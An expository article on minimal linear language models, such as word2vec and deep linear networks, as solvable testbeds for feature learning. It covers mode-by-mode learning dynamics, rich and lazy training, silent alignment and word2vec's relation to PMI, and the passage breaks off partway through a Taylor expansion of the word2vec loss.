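# Minimal linear language models as a testbed for feature learning in large networks

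## What is a minimal linear language model?

A minimal linear language model is a model trained on text whose scores come only from multiplying word vectors and weight matrices. It has no activation functions, the nonlinear steps (such as replacing negative numbers with zero) between the layers of ordinary neural networks. The best-known example is word2vec, which Tomas Mikolov and colleagues published in 2013. It assigns each word a vector, or list of numbers, and simple arithmetic on these vectors can complete analogies such as "man is to woman as king is to queen". Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, also begin by turning words into vectors, but they then apply dozens of nonlinear layers, and nobody can solve their training on paper. For some minimal models, researchers have derived what the model learns, in what order, and how long each part takes.

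Physics has long relied on simple, solvable cases. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, compare solvable networks to the harmonic oscillator and the hydrogen atom, which are simple enough to calculate exactly but still build intuition about much messier systems. According to *Three Mechanisms of Feature Learning in a Linear Network* (2024), solved models are attractive because researchers can work out how each parameter they control causally affects the outcome. These effects may not carry over to a large network.

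### From text to vectors

A minimal linear language model learns from a corpus, a long sequence of words from a vocabulary of $V$ distinct words. *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models* (Karkada, Simon and colleagues, 2025) uses about 2 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English Wikipedia and a vocabulary of 10,000. If the words are numbered from 1 to $V$, one-hot coding represents word $i$ as a vector $e_i$ with $V$ entries, all zero except for a 1 in position $i$. These vectors contain no information about meaning, so "cat" is as far from "dog" as it is from "parliament".

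The model can learn about meaning only from co-occurrence statistics, which measure how often each pair of words appears within the same short stretch of text. The frequency of word $i$ is $P_i$, and the probability that two words drawn from the same stretch are $i$ and $j$ is $P_{ij}$. If a writer picked every word at random, $P_{ij}$ would equal $P_iP_j$. For example, if two words each make up one in a thousand words of the corpus, the pair would come up by chance once in a million draws. If it actually comes up five times in a million, the words co-occur five times as often as chance, and the logarithm of that ratio, about 1.6, is their pointwise mutual information (PMI). The distributional hypothesis, which goes back to the linguist Zellig Harris in 1954, is the claim that such departures from chance reveal what words mean.

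An embedding is the vector of $d$ numbers that a model learns for a word, with $d$ much smaller than $V$; Karkada and colleagues' main experiments use 200. Stack the embeddings as the rows of a matrix $W$. Multiplying a one-hot vector by this matrix simply picks out one row, $w_i = W^\top e_i$, and the score of a pair of words is the inner product of their embeddings:

$$w_i \cdot w_j = e_i^\top W W^\top e_j .$$

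The score is high when the two vectors are long and point the same way. Training raises it for words that often occur together and lowers it for unrelated ones. Rotating all the embeddings together leaves every inner product unchanged, so only directions, lengths and angles can have meaning, not individual coordinates.

### Linear in the input, not in the weights

Double $e_i$ in the formula above and the score doubles. Double $W$ and the score quadruples, because $W$ enters twice. The word "linear" in "linear network" refers only to the input. (The loss, the measure of error that training reduces, may still turn scores into probabilities with a nonlinear function.)

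This changes how the network trains, as an example with two weights shows. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, reduce a network with one hidden layer to pairs of numbers $a$ and $b$ whose product has to match a target. If the target is 1, the error is $\tfrac12(1-ab)^2$. The settings $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ both have zero error, while the point halfway between them, $(0,0)$, has an error of ½. A convex function cannot rise between two minima, so this error is nonconvex. A single weight $c$ with error $\tfrac12(1-c)^2$ can produce the same outputs, and its error is convex.

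Now let training run as gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The single weight obeys $dc/dt = 1-c$ and, starting from zero, moves fastest at the very beginning. The pair obeys

$$\frac{da}{dt} = b\,(1-ab), \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = a\,(1-ab).$$

Each weight changes at a rate proportional to the other. If both start near zero, they barely change for a long time, then amplify each other, and their product rises quickly before levelling off near 1. The origin is a saddle point, where the loss surface is flat but curves down in one direction and up in another. Saxe and colleagues point out that simulations of nonlinear networks show the same long plateaus and abrupt improvements. A linear network with a hidden layer therefore reproduces behaviour that people had associated with much more complicated systems, even though it computes nothing that a single matrix could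 not.

Simon and colleagues compare this simplification with its opposite, which keeps the network nonlinear in the data but makes it linear in the weights. Training then reduces to a form of linear regression, which is easier to solve, but the network's internal representation barely changes from its starting point.

### Eigenvectors, singular values and low rank

A table of scores for 10,000 words has 100 million entries. A model with 200 numbers per word has 2 million weights, so it has to compress the table, and linear algebra gives the best way to do so. Take a vocabulary of two words, "doctor" and "nurse", and suppose that each should score 3 with itself and 1 with the other:

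$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying $M$ by the vector $(1,1)$ gives $(4,4)$, the same vector four times as long. Multiplying it by $(1,-1)$ gives $(2,-2)$, twice as long. Vectors whose direction a matrix leaves alone are its eigenvectors, and the stretching factors, here 4 and 2, are its eigenvalues. Together they rebuild the matrix as a sum of two simple pieces:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

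Each piece has rank one, meaning all its rows are multiples of a single row. A model with $d=1$ can produce only one such piece. Its best choice is the first piece, which gives both words the embedding $\sqrt2$ and misses every entry of $M$ by 1. By the Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem, keeping the strongest pieces gives the smallest sum of squared errors for a given rank. With $d=2$, the embeddings $(\sqrt2, 1)$ and $(\sqrt2, -1)$ reproduce $M$ exactly. The two words share the first coordinate and are distinguished by the sign of the second.

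Singular value decomposition (SVD) extends this to any matrix, including rectangular ones. It writes the matrix as a sum of pieces $s_k u_k v_k^\top$, where the singular value $s_k \ge 0$ measures the strength of the piece, $u_k$ is a pattern over the rows and $v_k$ is a pattern over the columns. A mode is one such pattern, or pair of patterns, together with its strength. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, give an example in which the rows are animals and plants and the columns are phrases such as "the organism that grows roots is". The strongest mode separates plants from animals, and the next one separates mammals from other animals, although nobody specified these categories by hand.

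Saxe and colleagues show that when the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, a linear network with $N$ hidden units converges to the closest rank-$N$ approximation of the correlations between the inputs and target outputs.

### Two working definitions of feature learning

Researchers do not agree on a definition of feature learning. According to Simon and colleagues, everyone accepts that, at a minimum, the network's internal activations on a given input must change during training. Networks whose activations change substantially are called "rich", and those whose activations hardly change are called "lazy". Karkada and colleagues use two stricter criteria. The weights must move well away from their initial values, and the weight matrices must come to project the data onto subspaces (lines, planes or higher-dimensional equivalents through the origin) that matter for the task.

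The two-word example shows why both criteria are necessary. If the words start with tiny random embeddings, multiplying those embeddings by a thousand would move the weights far from where they started, but the embeddings would still point in random directions and the model would have learned nothing about doctors or nurses. Training on $M$ with $d=1$ makes the two embeddings both grow and become equal, so that they line up with the eigenvector $(1,1)$. Karkada and colleagues argue that word2vec meets both criteria on real text.

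"Feature" has no settled definition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three: any function of the input, any property that humans can interpret, and any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They write with the third in mind and concede that it is slightly circular. The problem is smaller in the theory of word embeddings, where the features are the modes of the data statistics, which anyone can compute.

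### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks encode many concepts as directions in the space of their internal vectors. In the version Elhage and colleagues popularized, each feature $f$ has a direction $W_f$, and a network represents several features at once by summing their directions, each scaled by its feature's strength. The standard example is a difference vector, one word's embedding minus that of a paired word. If king minus queen roughly equals man minus woman, that shared difference is a direction for gender.

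"Linear" now describes only the last step, from the feature's strength to the internal vector. The feature itself may be a complicated, nonlinear function of the text, so a highly nonlinear network can still satisfy the hypothesis.

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) distinguishes a strong form of the hypothesis, in which all features are directions, from a weak form, in which some are. The strong form has counterexamples, such as transformers that place the days of the week on a circle, and the weak form is hard to refute. Whether a representation looks linear depends on which features researchers look for. In a network trained on records of the board game Othello, linear readouts of whether a square held a black or a white stone reached only 62–75% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 99% when the readouts instead predicted whether the stone belonged to the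 player about to move or to the opponent.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that there is no single linear representation hypothesis, because researchers use "direction" for different mathematical objects. A difference vector is a displacement, while a probe measures a concept by taking an inner product. If the space is stretched tenfold along one axis, a displacement along that axis grows tenfold, but the probe's weight on that axis has to shrink tenfold to give the same reading. Evidence for one kind of direction is therefore not automatically evidence for the other, and word analogies concern displacements.

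### The transformer, and what four simpler models leave out

Most large language models are transformers, a design that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. An embedding matrix turns each token into a vector, which enters the residual stream, a running total to which every later layer adds its output. Attention layers alternate with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), and GPT-3, from 2020, has 96 of each. In an attention layer, several heads work in parallel, and each computes a query, a key and a value vector for every token. A softmax exponentiates the inner products of queries and keys and rescales them to sum to one. The head uses the results as weights when it adds earlier tokens' values to the current token. An MLP processes each token separately and applies a nonlinear activation between two matrices. At the end, an unembedding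 matrix gives every possible next token a score, and another softmax converts the scores into probabilities.

A large model ends by taking an inner product, just as word2vec does. In the notation of *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026), the probability of token $y$ after context $x$ is proportional to $\exp(\lambda(x)^\top\gamma(y))$, where $\lambda(x)$ is a vector for the context and $\gamma(y)$ is a vector for the token. The two match exactly only in this final step, and Lee and colleagues warn against applying theorems that rest on this formula to the layers before it.

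Word2vec computes scores directly from embeddings, with no attention or MLP in between. It ignores the order of words within a stretch of text and gives "bank" the same vector whether the word refers to a river or to money. It is also trained on a different task, distinguishing pairs of words that occurred together from pairs drawn at random. Karkada and colleagues solve a closely related model, the quadratic word embedding model (QWEM), which replaces word2vec's loss with a fourth-order approximation.

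The deep linear network keeps the stack of layers but removes attention and every activation function, leaving a product of matrices, $W_L\cdots W_1x$. Since this product can always be multiplied out into one matrix, extra layers can change the network's behaviour only through their effect on learning. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) recommends using deep linear networks to isolate this effect. The input doesn't have to be text, and Saxe and colleagues used artificial patterns generated from a branching tree, but with one-hot words as input the network becomes a language model.

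A linear next-token predictor performs the same task as a large language model. In its simplest form, it is a transformer with no layers, which embeds the current token and multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix to predict the next token. Elhage and colleagues note that such a model can at best approximate bigram statistics, the frequencies with which one token directly follows another. They also find the same product of matrices inside every transformer, as a direct path around the layers, where it helps with pairs such as "Barack" and "Obama". Zhao and Thrampoulidis allow longer contexts by giving each distinct context in the training text its own freely adjustable vector. Their model has no network to compute this vector from the words, so it cannot handle a context that the training text did not contain.

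The linear attention model lets positions exchange information but has no softmax in its attention and no nonlinear activations. Queries, keys and values still multiply one another, so the output is cubic in the token vectors, which makes this the least literally linear of these models. Engineers use the term "linear attention" more broadly. *Degrees of Freedom for Linear Attention* (2025) uses it for approximations to softmax attention built from inner products of features that may be nonlinear.

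### Four tests of a stand-in

A solvable model is a useful substitute for a large one to the extent that it passes four tests. The second and fourth correspond to two qualities, "predictive" and "humble", that Simon and colleagues want in any theory of deep learning.

1. The model shows the phenomenon. Ahn, Yun and colleagues (2023), in *Linear attention is (maybe) all you need (to understand transformer optimization)*, trained shallow linear transformers on regression problems and saw several prominent features of ordinary transformer training. This is the easiest test to pass, since two systems can behave alike for different reasons.

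2. The theory predicts numbers without fitting them. Karkada and colleagues computed embeddings directly from corpus statistics and the training settings. These solved 66.3% of a standard set of analogies, against 68.0% for word2vec itself.

3. The predictions hold in larger models. The learning curves that Saxe and colleagues derived were a reasonable match for a small nonlinear network on one task, but they thought the agreement probably depended on the problem. Karkada and colleagues did not train at a scale that anyone would now consider state of the art.

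4. Researchers know where the model fails. The exact solution in *Three Mechanisms of Feature Learning in a Linear Network* requires all the inputs to lie along a single line. A more instructive failure comes from Elhage and colleagues, who trained a small network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and discarded the rest, much as a low-rank approximation would. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon and relied on a nonlinear activation to filter out the overlap, which no linear model can do.

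## How can a linear network learn features?

Unlike a single matrix, which has no hidden layer, a linear network with a hidden layer develops internal features as it trains. This happens because the weights amplify each other, as in the two-weight example above. In a full network, this can happen for every pattern in the data at once, and the strongest patterns grow first. Saxe and colleagues derived this in 2013 by reducing the training equations to one pair of numbers per pattern. The reduction needs several assumptions, and it matters where each one enters because later work has removed some of them.

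### From matrices to modes

The network multiplies an input vector $x$ by a matrix $W_1$ to get the hidden activations, then multiplies those by $W_2$ to get its output. Training minimizes the average squared distance between $W_2W_1x$ and a target vector $y$. If the learning rate is small, many examples go by before the weights change noticeably, and gradient descent approaches the gradient flow

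$$\tau\frac{dW_1}{dt} = W_2^\top\left(\Sigma_{yx} - W_2W_1\Sigma_{xx}\right), \qquad \tau\frac{dW_2}{dt} = \left(\Sigma_{yx} - W_2W_1\Sigma_{xx}\right)W_1^\top .$$

Here $\tau$ is a time constant, the inverse of the learning rate. The matrix $\Sigma_{xx}$ is the average of $xx^\top$ and measures how the inputs vary together, while $\Sigma_{yx}$ is the average of $yx^\top$ and measures how the targets vary with the inputs. The only assumptions so far are the square loss and the small learning rate, and under them the data affect learning only through these two matrices.

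The next assumption is whitened inputs, $\Sigma_{xx}=I$, so the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance. One-hot words have a diagonal $\Sigma_{xx}$, but its diagonal entries are the word frequencies, so a corpus would satisfy the assumption (up to a constant factor) only if every word were equally common. With whitened inputs, the bracket in both equations becomes $\Sigma_{yx}-W_2W_1$, the difference between the correlations in the data and the map the network computes.

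Singular value decomposition now splits $\Sigma_{yx}$ into modes $s_k u_k v_k^\top$. Let $a_k = W_1v_k$ be the hidden activations that the input pattern $v_k$ produces, and let $b_k = W_2^\top u_k$ be the weights that lead from the hidden layer to the output pattern $u_k$. The network has learned mode $k$ when $a_k\cdot b_k$ equals $s_k$. In these terms the first equation becomes

$$\tau\frac{da_k}{dt} = (s_k - a_k\cdot b_k)\,b_k \;-\; \sum_{j\neq k}(a_k\cdot b_j)\,b_j ,$$

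and the second is the same with $a$ and $b$ exchanged. The term before the minus sign pulls $a_k$ and $b_k$ towards each other and lengthens them until their product reaches $s_k$. The sum is competition, which pushes $a_k$ away from the hidden directions that other modes use.

Competition makes the equations hard to solve from an arbitrary start, so Saxe and colleagues assumed an aligned one. Each mode gets its own direction in the hidden layer, at right angles to all the others, and both $a_k$ and $b_k$ start out along it. Every product $a_k\cdot b_j$ between different modes is then zero and remains zero. *Neural LoFi with Backward Coupling* (2026) derives the same reduction and notes that modes would interact under any other kind of start. Once they are independent, only the two lengths matter, and they follow the two-weight example with a target of $s$ instead of 1:

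$$\tau\frac{da}{dt} = b\,(s-ab), \qquad \tau\frac{db}{dt} = a\,(s-ab).$$

The quantity $a^2-b^2$ never changes, so weights that start equal stay equal. Assuming that they do (a balanced start), the strength $u=ab$ obeys

$$\tau\frac{du}{dt} = 2u\,(s-u), \qquad u(t) = \frac{s\,e^{2st/\tau}}{e^{2st/\tau}-1+s/u_0},$$

where $u_0$ is its initial value. This is the logistic curve, which also describes a population that grows exponentially until it runs out of food.

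### How long each mode takes

For small $u_0$, a mode reaches half its final height at about $(\tau/2s)\ln(s/u_0)$. In units of time where $\tau=2$, this is $(1/s)\ln(s/u_0)$. If three modes have strengths of 4, 1 and 0.5, and all their weights start at 0.01, then $u_0=0.0001$. The strongest mode reaches half its final height at about $\ln(40{,}000)/4 \approx 2.6$.

| Strength of the mode | Half height, two layers | Time from 10% to 90%, two layers | Half height, one layer |
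|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.6 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 9.2 | 4.4 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 17.0 | 8.8 | 1.4 |

(With $\tau=1$, as in the earlier two-weight example, every time in the table halves, and the two-layer network reaches half height at 1.3, 4.6 and 8.5.)

At time 4 the strongest mode is more than 99% complete, while the middle one has reached about half a percent of its final height. The logarithm hardly affects this order, since it only varies from 8.5 to 10.6, while the factor $1/s$ varies eightfold. Smaller initial weights make the steps look more abrupt, because each mode starts rising later but takes exactly as long to rise. If the weights begin at 0.0001 instead of 0.01, the modes reach half their final heights at times 5.0, 18.4 and 35.5.

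### Why one matrix behaves differently

A network with a single matrix $W$ and whitened inputs obeys $\tau\,dW/dt = \Sigma_{yx}-W$. Starting from zero, each mode follows $s(1-e^{-t/\tau})$. The strength $s$ sets the curve's height but does not appear in the exponent, so every mode reaches half its final height at $\tau\ln 2$, the 1.4 in the last column. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, conclude that a shallow network learns essentially all modes at the same time.

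If the inputs are not whitened, a single matrix does learn some directions before others. It first fits the directions along which the inputs vary most. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (Martin, Bach and Biroli, 2026) points out that this is why stopping linear regression early acts as a filter on the data. But how fast the matrix learns each direction depends only on the inputs, whereas in the two-layer network it depends on how strongly the inputs predict the targets.

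To see where the difference comes from, write $G=\Sigma_{yx}-W_2W_1$ for the remaining error and apply the product rule to $W_2W_1$:

$$\tau\frac{d(W_2W_1)}{dt} = W_2W_2^\top G + G\,W_1^\top W_1 .$$

The single matrix moves along $G$, while the product moves along $G$ multiplied by the network's weights. A mode with tiny weights therefore responds to only a tiny fraction of its error. The response grows with the weights, so a mode with a slight lead pulls further ahead. Optimization researchers call a matrix that rescales a gradient this way a preconditioner. For networks with a single output and any number of layers, *Depth Improves Training-Time Scaling for Difficult Tasks in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) derives a preconditioner that always depends on the current weights.

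The hidden layer changes along with the strengths. Apart from an arbitrary rotation, an input's activation along mode $k$ is $\sqrt{u_k}$ times its entry in the pattern $v_k$. The inputs' activations therefore all start near zero and spread out along one mode after another. For the strongest mode in the table, the weights grow from 0.01 to 2, which is enough movement to meet the first of Karkada and colleagues' two criteria for feature learning. The derivation has so far assumed the second, alignment with the task.

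### Animals and plants before birds and fish

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli wanted to explain how children acquire concepts. Developmental psychologists had found that children generally learn broad distinctions before fine ones, and that long periods of little change can end in abrupt reorganization. As they learn, children may firmly believe things that nobody could have shown them, for example that worms have bones. Simulated nonlinear networks had already reproduced the progression from broad to fine distinctions, but there was no mathematical explanation of why it occurred.

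The linear model takes an item as input and has to output its properties. The simplest dataset contains a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose, and a version of it is small enough to solve by hand. Suppose all four grow, the two animals move, the two plants have roots, and each item has one property of its own: the canary flies, the salmon swims, the oak has bark and the rose has petals. Each item then has three properties, and shares two with its closest relative and one with each of the other two items. The item-by-item matrix of these counts has eigenvalues 7, 3, 1 and 1, and their square roots are the singular values of the dataset.

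The strongest mode, with a strength of about 2.6, contains what all four items have in common. The next, at 1.7, separates animals from plants. The last two, both at 1, separate the canary from the salmon and the oak from the rose. If we use the same starting weights and time units as in the table, but count properties instead of averaging them (which only rescales time), the common mode reaches half height at 3.8, the animal-plant mode at 5.6, and the last two at 9.2.

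The network in this example also makes a temporary error about whether a salmon can fly. Its prediction is a sum over modes. When fully learned, the common mode adds 0.25, because one of the four items flies. The animal mode adds another 0.25, because the only flier is an animal. The mode that separates canary from salmon subtracts 0.5. Because the network learns this mode late, the prediction climbs to about 0.43 shortly before time 7 and then falls back to zero. Saxe and colleagues call such episodes illusory correlations and prove that a one-layer network never has them. In a one-layer network trained on this example, the three contributions grow in proportion, so they cancel throughout training.

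For larger hierarchies, Saxe and colleagues passed each property down an evolutionary tree, with a small chance of mutation along every branch. They computed the singular value decomposition of the data and found that broader distinctions always have larger singular values. When they put these values into the logistic curves, the internal representations separated in the same order as in the earlier nonlinear simulation: animals from plants, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, then individual items.

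A distinction also has to stand out from noise before the network can learn it at all. In a dataset of $N_o$ items and $N_f$ properties, take a category of $K_o$ items that tend to share $K_f$ properties. Saxe and colleagues showed that learning depends on a single number,

$$\mathcal{C} = \mathrm{SNR}\,\frac{K_oK_f}{\sqrt{N_oN_f}},$$

where SNR is a signal-to-noise ratio that compares how often these properties occur inside the category and outside it. At $\mathcal{C}\le 1$ the network does not pick up the category. The threshold is low: among 1,000 items with 1,600 properties, at an SNR of 1, a category of 40 items sharing 40 properties already exceeds it.

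The evidence for the theory as an account of how children learn is qualitative, and the hierarchy was in the data from the start. People also name and recognize things fastest at an intermediate level ("bird" rather than "animal" or "robin"), whereas tree-structured data always give the advantage to the broadest category. Saxe and colleagues could produce an intermediate advantage by making the intermediate categories strongly dissimilar to one another, which is possible but adds an assumption about the world. The theory is much firmer as an account of networks. Later work on word embeddings builds on its idea that features are modes of the data statistics and that training picks them up from strongest to weakest.

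### Rich and lazy training

All of this relies on small initial weights. To see what large ones do, take a single mode with $s=1$ and a hidden layer of 100 units, so that $a$ and $b$ are lists of 100 weights each. The strength $u=a\cdot b$ then obeys

$$\tau\frac{du}{dt} = \left(|a|^2+|b|^2\right)(s-u).$$

If every weight starts at $+1$ or $-1$, with the signs arranged so that the products cancel and $u=0$, the factor $|a|^2+|b|^2$ is 200. To bring $u$ up to 1, the network only has to change each weight by about 0.005. The factor therefore stays close to 200, and the error decays exponentially, as in a one-layer network but 200 times faster. In this case, called the lazy regime, the hidden layer responds to its inputs almost exactly as it did before training.

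If the weights instead start at $\pm0.001$, the factor begins at 0.0002, and the network cannot reach the target until the lengths of $a$ and $b$ have grown a hundredfold, from 0.01 to about 1. The factor grows with them, which produces the S-shaped curve. This is the rich regime. Both networks end up computing the same function.

The overall size of the weights is only part of the story. In a network with a single hidden unit, let $a$ start at 10 and $b$ at 0, again with a target of 1. The weight $b$ has to reach only 0.1, and $a$ ends at 10.0005. Training is lazy because the two layers are unequal, even though the initial output is zero. Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024), in *From Lazy to Rich*, solved two-layer networks exactly for every degree of such imbalance, which they define by

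$$W_2^\top W_2 - W_1W_1^\top = \lambda I .$$

For aligned weights, the learning curves are logistic when $\lambda$ is close to zero and become exponential as $\lambda$ grows large in either direction. Dominé and colleagues also examined the representations that networks learned from a hierarchical dataset of living things. In a balanced network, the representations in both layers matched the hierarchy after training. With a strong imbalance, the layer that started large represented all items as equally different, while the layer that started small still learned the hierarchy, at a much smaller scale.

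Training conserves the difference between the two products in this definition. Small random weights start with a difference close to zero, so they remain nearly balanced throughout training, however large they grow. This is why small initial weights reliably lead to the rich regime, and why assuming $a=b$ introduces so little error there.

### Silent alignment

The aligned start is a much bigger assumption. Setting it up would require computing the singular vectors of the data beforehand, which is most of what the network is supposed to learn. Random weights point in arbitrary directions, but when they are small, they align almost immediately, before the loss noticeably falls. Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021) named this effect silent alignment in *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners*.

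The mechanism follows from the mode equations. Near zero, every product of two weights is negligible compared with $s$, which leaves

$$\tau\frac{da}{dt} = s\,b, \qquad \tau\frac{db}{dt} = s\,a .$$

The sum $a+b$ grows as $e^{st/\tau}$ and the difference $a-b$ shrinks as $e^{-st/\tau}$. So $a$ and $b$, which began in unrelated directions, become parallel and equally long, as the aligned solution requires. For the mode of strength 4 in the table, the difference has shrunk 55-fold relative to the sum by time 1. If the network's strength in this mode starts at around 0.0001, it has reached only about 0.005 by then, and the mode's contribution to the loss has fallen by 0.3%.

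The modes also separate by strength. Martin and colleagues show that the network's leading directions turn towards the leading modes of the data at a rate set by the difference in strength between each mode and the next. A direction with singular value $\sigma$ grows by a factor of $e^{2\sigma t}$ (with $\tau=1$), so even a modest gap soon makes the stronger direction dominate the weaker one.

Alignment takes a time of order $1/s$, however small the initial weights are, while fitting the data takes about $(1/s)\ln(s/\sigma^2)$, where $\sigma$ is now the initial scale of the weights. Smaller initial weights therefore delay only the fitting. If they are small enough, the network is already aligned and balanced by the time the loss starts to fall, and the logistic curves describe the rest of training. The random start affects these curves only through $u_0$. Even a tenfold error in $u_0$ shifts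 the time of half height by only $2.3/s$ in the units of the table, which matters less the longer the wait.

Saxe and colleagues had seen the agreement in 2013 without this explanation. They trained a linear network from small random weights on 32 input patterns, each paired with 1,000 properties. The logistic formula was an excellent approximation, although competition between modes caused some delay. Atanasov and colleagues then looked for silent alignment in a nonlinear network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones in whitened images. They tracked its neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a training step on one example changes the output for another. The kernel had aligned with the task by about time 50, but the loss did not begin to change until about time 300.

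A flat loss curve during training is therefore weak evidence that nothing is changing in the network. Martin and colleagues describe the loss as a poor indicator of when features are learned.

### Exact solutions with fewer assumptions

Atanasov and colleagues derived their phases by approximation, but Martin and colleagues have since obtained exact results for networks whose input, hidden and output layers all grow large together. In their setup, $W_2$ starts at zero and $W_1$ starts with random orthogonal directions of equal small length, set by a number $\rho$. As $\rho$ shrinks, alignment still happens at times of order one while the loss stays at its initial value. By time $c\ln(1/\rho)$, the network has recovered every mode stronger than $1/(2c)$ and none of the weaker ones, provided the hidden layer is wide enough to hold the stronger modes. The aligned solution has the same timing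 rule, but this result does not assume that the weights start aligned.

They also found that the loss falls in steps when there are a few well-separated modes, but that with very many modes the steps merge and a threshold moves smoothly down through the singular values. Alignment also slows down. If there is a gap below the modes in question, the error in their directions shrinks exponentially, but where singular values are close together, the guaranteed rate is only $1/t$. The case with many closely spaced modes is probably more relevant to language, because a vocabulary of thousands of words can produce thousands of them.

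An orthogonal start is still more structured than what practitioners use. *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026) points out that an ordinary random start, with weights drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution, satisfies neither the aligned assumption nor the exactly balanced one that Fukumizu used for a solution in 1998. The paper's explicit solutions hold for Gaussian starts with no further constraint.

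The assumption of whitened inputs has been harder to remove. *On the Specialization of Neural Modules* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2024) uses a logistic solution for unwhitened inputs that works if $\Sigma_{xx}$ and $\Sigma_{yx}$ share their input patterns $v_k$. A mode whose input pattern has variance $\delta$ then grows to $s/\delta$ instead of $s$, and its speed still depends on $s$. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (2026) concludes that no closed-form solution at finite times is feasible without shared patterns.

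Silent alignment also weakens. Martin and colleagues expect the weights to still align with $\Sigma_{yx}$ at first, because $\Sigma_{xx}$ drops out of the equations when the weights are tiny. But the map that minimizes the loss is $\Sigma_{yx}\Sigma_{xx}^{-1}$, whose directions are generally different, so the weights have to realign while the loss is falling. Atanasov and colleagues observed this in experiments with unwhitened data.

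Text has this problem. Because some words are far more common than others, the eigenvectors of $\Sigma_{xx}$ for one-hot inputs are individual words, while a useful mode such as animals against plants involves many words at once. The two sets of patterns do not match, so the solution that Jarvis and colleagues use does not apply. Karkada and colleagues obtain the same logistic curves for their solvable version of word2vec, but their model factorizes a symmetric table of word pairs and has no separate input covariance.

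## What does word2vec learn, and in what order?

Word2vec learns the strongest eigenvectors of a table of word-pair statistics, approximately one at a time. On Wikipedia, the first ones correspond to broad topics such as biography and government. Karkada and colleagues derived this for QWEM, an approximation of word2vec, and compared the two on real text. Researchers had known since 2014 what word2vec would learn if its embeddings had unlimited dimensions, but not what it learns when they have only a few hundred.

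### Telling real pairs from random ones

The usual version of word2vec, skip-gram with negative sampling, learns to tell real pairs of words from fake ones. Real pairs are words that occur together in a window that slides along the text. For each real pair, word2vec makes $k$ fake ones by keeping the first word and drawing the second at random from the corpus. Each word has two vectors, $w$ for when it comes first in a pair and $w'$ for when it comes second. The model gives the pair $(i,j)$ a score $x_{ij} = w_i\cdot w'_j$ and converts the score into a probability $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ that the pair is real. After training, people usually keep only $w$.

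Averaged over the corpus, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i,j}\Big[P_{ij}\log\!\left(1+e^{-x_{ij}}\right) + k\,P_iP_j\log\!\left(1+e^{x_{ij}}\right)\Big].$$

The term with $P_{ij}$ shrinks as the scores of real pairs rise, and the term with $P_iP_j$ shrinks as the scores of random pairs fall. Most pairs of words turn up both as real pairs and as fakes, so the best score is a compromise. Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* (2014), found it by setting the derivative with respect to each score to zero:

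$$P_{ij}\,\sigma(-x_{ij}) = k\,P_iP_j\,\sigma(x_{ij}) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad x_{ij} = \log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_iP_j} - \log k .$$

With $k=1$ this is exactly the PMI of the two words. Suppose a pair occurs five times as often as chance. It then appears as a real pair five times for each time it appears as a fake one, so the best probability is 5/6, which corresponds to a score of $\log 5 \approx 1.6$. With $k=5$ it appears equally often as real and as fake, so the best score is zero. Changing the number of fake pairs shifts every score in the table by the same amount.

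### Why the PMI result is incomplete

The embeddings contain far fewer numbers than there are scores, so training can't set every score independently, although the derivation assumes it can. Most scores must therefore differ from their targets, and the formula for the targets doesn't determine which ones differ or by how much.

Two words that never occur together have a PMI of minus infinity, which is a problem for the natural guess that word2vec finds the closest low-rank approximation to the PMI table, the one that singular value decomposition provides. A common repair, positive PMI, replaces every negative entry with zero. Levy and Goldberg justify this intuitively by noting that people can easily think of words that go with "Canada", such as "snow", but find it much harder to name words that don't.

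They tested this on 1.5 billion tokens of Wikipedia with a vocabulary of 189,533 words. With $k=1$, using the positive PMI values as scores came within 0.0001% of the lowest possible loss. Word2vec with 1,000 dimensions was 7.4% above it, and a 1,000-dimensional SVD of positive PMI was 24% above it. But on analogies about grammar ("good is to best as smart is to smartest"), word2vec answered 59% correctly, while the full table of positive PMI values and its SVD each answered about 45% correctly. A lower loss did not mean better analogies, so word2vec's advantage had to come from which errors it makes when it cannot fit everything.

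Levy and Goldberg suspected that the advantage came from weighting. A common pair contributes many terms to the loss and a rare pair only a few, so word2vec should fit common pairs more accurately, whereas ordinary SVD weights every cell of the table equally. This was hard to check by calculation because no efficient method is known for finding the best weighted low-rank approximation in general.

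### Approximating the loss first

Karkada and colleagues simplified the loss and solved it with a limit on the rank, instead of solving the exact loss without the limit and imposing it afterward. They also tied the weights by setting $w'_i = w_i$, so each word has a single vector.

Near a score of zero, the loss for a real pair has the Taylor series

$$\log(1+e^{-x}) = \log 2 - \frac{x}{2} + \frac{x^2}{8} - \frac{x^4}{192} + \cdots .$$

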